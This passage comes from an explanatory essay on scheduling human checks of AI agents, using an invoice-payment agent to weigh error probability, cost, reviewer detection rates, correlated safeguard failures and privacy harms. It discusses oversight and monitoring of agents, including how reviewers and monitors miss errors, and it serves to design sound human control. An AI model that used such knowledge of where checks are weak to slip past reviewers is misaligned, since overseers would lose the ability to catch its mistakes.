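Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedule on 48 people from a university. Each person supervised a simulated agent on three tasks: filling a shopping cart (8 steps), editing an image (12 steps) and playing the cooking game *Overcooked* (16 steps). Participants did each task twice with different content, once with the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end. Simulating the agent kept its speed and errors the same under both conditions, and it made its error at the same point both times. Each person also did one run without an error.

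The schedule reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred it. It cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the error came late, the schedule added 4.5%, because the agent had little left to redo. The average time per confirmation also fell by 38%, since people had fewer steps to consider at once.

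The 13.54% probably overstates the saving in ordinary use. The comparison appears to cover only the paired runs, which all contained an error. If steps were as reliable as the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have no error, and extra checks in those runs would only take up time. The researchers also assumed that a user who checks a step always judges it correctly, but in their first study, people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 runs. At the detection rates in Anthropic's experiment, a user making an early check would often approve the mistake and then wrongly treat all the earlier steps as sound.

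The finding that early checks save the most time applies to work that an agent can redo. In the invoice job, the costliest action, paying the supplier, comes near the end, and running the agent again can't undo it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and suggest adding money and risk.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* spaces checks by a reliability target instead. If each step is right with probability at least q, given that the earlier steps were right, the largest number of steps between checks is:

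L = ln τ / ln q, rounded down

τ is the lowest acceptable probability that every step since the last check is right. With q at 95% and τ at 50%, the agent can take 13 steps between checks, but with τ at 90% it can take only two. The formula can show how often to check if somebody has already chosen a target, but the paper leaves open whether the intermediate checks repay their cost.

### When simpler rules do as well

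A company may prefer a rule that needs no estimates, such as checking every irreversible action. Krentsel and colleagues recommend requiring explicit approval for actions that are irreversible or visible outside the system, and limiting the agent to reversible actions when nobody is available to answer questions. Such a rule is a sensible default until someone has estimated p and c, and it does about as well as the value rule when irreversible actions are few and costly and the reviewer can see the error at that point.

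The invoice job doesn't quite meet these conditions. All forty payments may be hard to reverse, including small ones. If the agent got one in 200 payments of £100 wrong and lost the full amount each time, p × c would be £0.50, which is less than any review would cost. The rule would also leave out the most valuable check, the one on edits to a supplier's bank details, because those edits are easy to reverse until somebody pays into the new account.

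Another simple rule is to check whatever the agent is unsure of. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (2026), a study of workflows built with the software n8n, describes one for tracking invoice payments that sends ambiguous cases to a person over Slack and waits for a decision. Only 2.78% of the workflows put a person between the language model's output and the resulting action. Hossain and colleagues similarly think people are most valuable where an automatic monitor can't reach a verdict. Krentsel and colleagues suggest also escalating unfamiliar cases, such as the first four-figure refund after thousands of refunds below $100, so that a check doesn't always depend on the agent or monitor detecting its own uncertainty.

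This works well if doubtful cases contain more errors and all the errors cost about the same. For example, at d = 0.6, checking a match pays once p exceeds 8.3%. The average p is only 3%, but if one in five of the matches the agent flags as doubtful is wrong, checking those would save a net £2.80 per match.

An agent's uncertainty is a poor guide to which subtasks need checking, because the stakes differ. An agent that is 60% sure of a match risks £16 on average, while one that is 98% sure of a new bank account risks £400. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) makes the general point that, for agents acting on stored information, the best decision depends on the stakes, which a score based only on the information's reliability leaves out. A check is also worthless if no possible result would change what the agent does next.

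Random sampling does nearly as well as careful placement when the steps are alike. Zhou and colleagues simulated schedules that checked steps at random, running each 5,000 times. With the right number of checks, the random schedules took only slightly longer than the best one. The steps in the invoice job are not alike, however, because p × c ranges from £1.20 to £400. Checking a random tenth of the changes to bank details would lose nine-tenths of the value of checking them all.

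Sampling is more useful for learning whether p has changed. SPC for Excel warns that a factory that normally inspects no parts should still test enough to know whether the supplier's defect rate is stable. Checking four matches a month would lose the invoice company about £5, which is a reasonable price for early warning if a new version of the model is worse at matching. However, a sample that small would reveal only a large change.

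### If nobody knows p

An obvious objection is that the rule requires a probability that nobody knows, especially for rare errors. But the company only needs to know whether p is above the level at which the checkpoint breaks even. Ignoring wrongful stops, that level is:

break-even p = r / (d × c)

| What the reviewer checks | Estimated p | Break-even p at d = 0.6 | Break-even p at d = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|---|
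| A change of bank details | 2% | 0.04% | 0.18% |
| A large payment | 0.5% | 0.22% | 0.98% |
| A match between invoice and order | 3% | 8.3% | 37% |

For bank details, the check would still be worthwhile at either detection rate even if the estimate were ten times too high. For matches, the value of p estimated from a year of logs is well below the break-even level. The estimate matters most for large payments, where it lies between the two break-even levels. The company should therefore focus on testing the agent with large payments and measuring how many wrong amounts the bookkeeper catches.

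Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with an estimate from published tests and updating it as the agent works. Suppose the company starts with an estimate of one failure in 50 for bank details and gives it as much weight as 50 real attempts. After a year with six requests and no failures, the estimate would fall only to one in 56. This is better than concluding from the logs that the risk is zero, but the new estimate still depends mostly on the starting one.

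### If errors are linked

The rule values each checkpoint separately, but errors in different steps often share a cause. This affects the combined value of several checks, though not the average saving from a single one. If a misread supplier name leads to a wrong match and then to a wrong payment, the company should count that loss only once when it adds up the savings from its checks.

The value of a second reviewer depends heavily on whether both reviewers miss the same errors. Suppose two people check each change of bank details, and each catches 60% of forgeries. If their misses are unrelated, the second person catches 60% of the forgeries the first one missed, which is worth £91 after the cost of the review. If they miss the same forgeries, the second review catches nothing new and loses the £5 it costs. Giving the second person different evidence, such as a direct call to the supplier,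 should bring the value of their review closer to £91.

A company that doesn't know how errors are linked can calculate the worst case. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) proposes measuring each tool's failure rate in repeated trials, then bounding the probability that a run breaks a policy without assuming that the failures are independent. Links between failures can matter a little or a lot, depending on which probability the company needs. If three safeguards fail 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is between 3% and 6%, however the failures are linked. The chance that all three fail together is 0.0006% if they are independent, but could be as high as 1% if they are linked. The company should therefore be wary of using the lower figure for a forgery that has to get past all three.

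### Harms that should not have a price

Some harms don't belong in the calculation. Suppose a counsellor's invoice names the employee who received treatment, and the agent attaches it to a summary for the whole finance department. The company may lose no money, so its c would be close to zero, but the employee would suffer a serious breach of privacy. Putting a figure on that harm would let the company accept it to save a few minutes of a bookkeeper's time.

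The company should deal with such cases before it applies the rule. It can stop the agent from sending attachments, or require a person's approval every time. Zhou and colleagues propose studying mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, regardless of how accurate the agent seems. But a mandatory check gives little protection if the reviewer misses most of the errors. For these harms, the company should set a minimum detection rate and test whether its reviewers reach it. If they do not, it should not give the agent access to the data.

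Mandatory checks also use up the reviewer's attention, so the list has to stay short. A bookkeeper who has to approve every attachment because one might contain medical information will probably start approving them without opening them.
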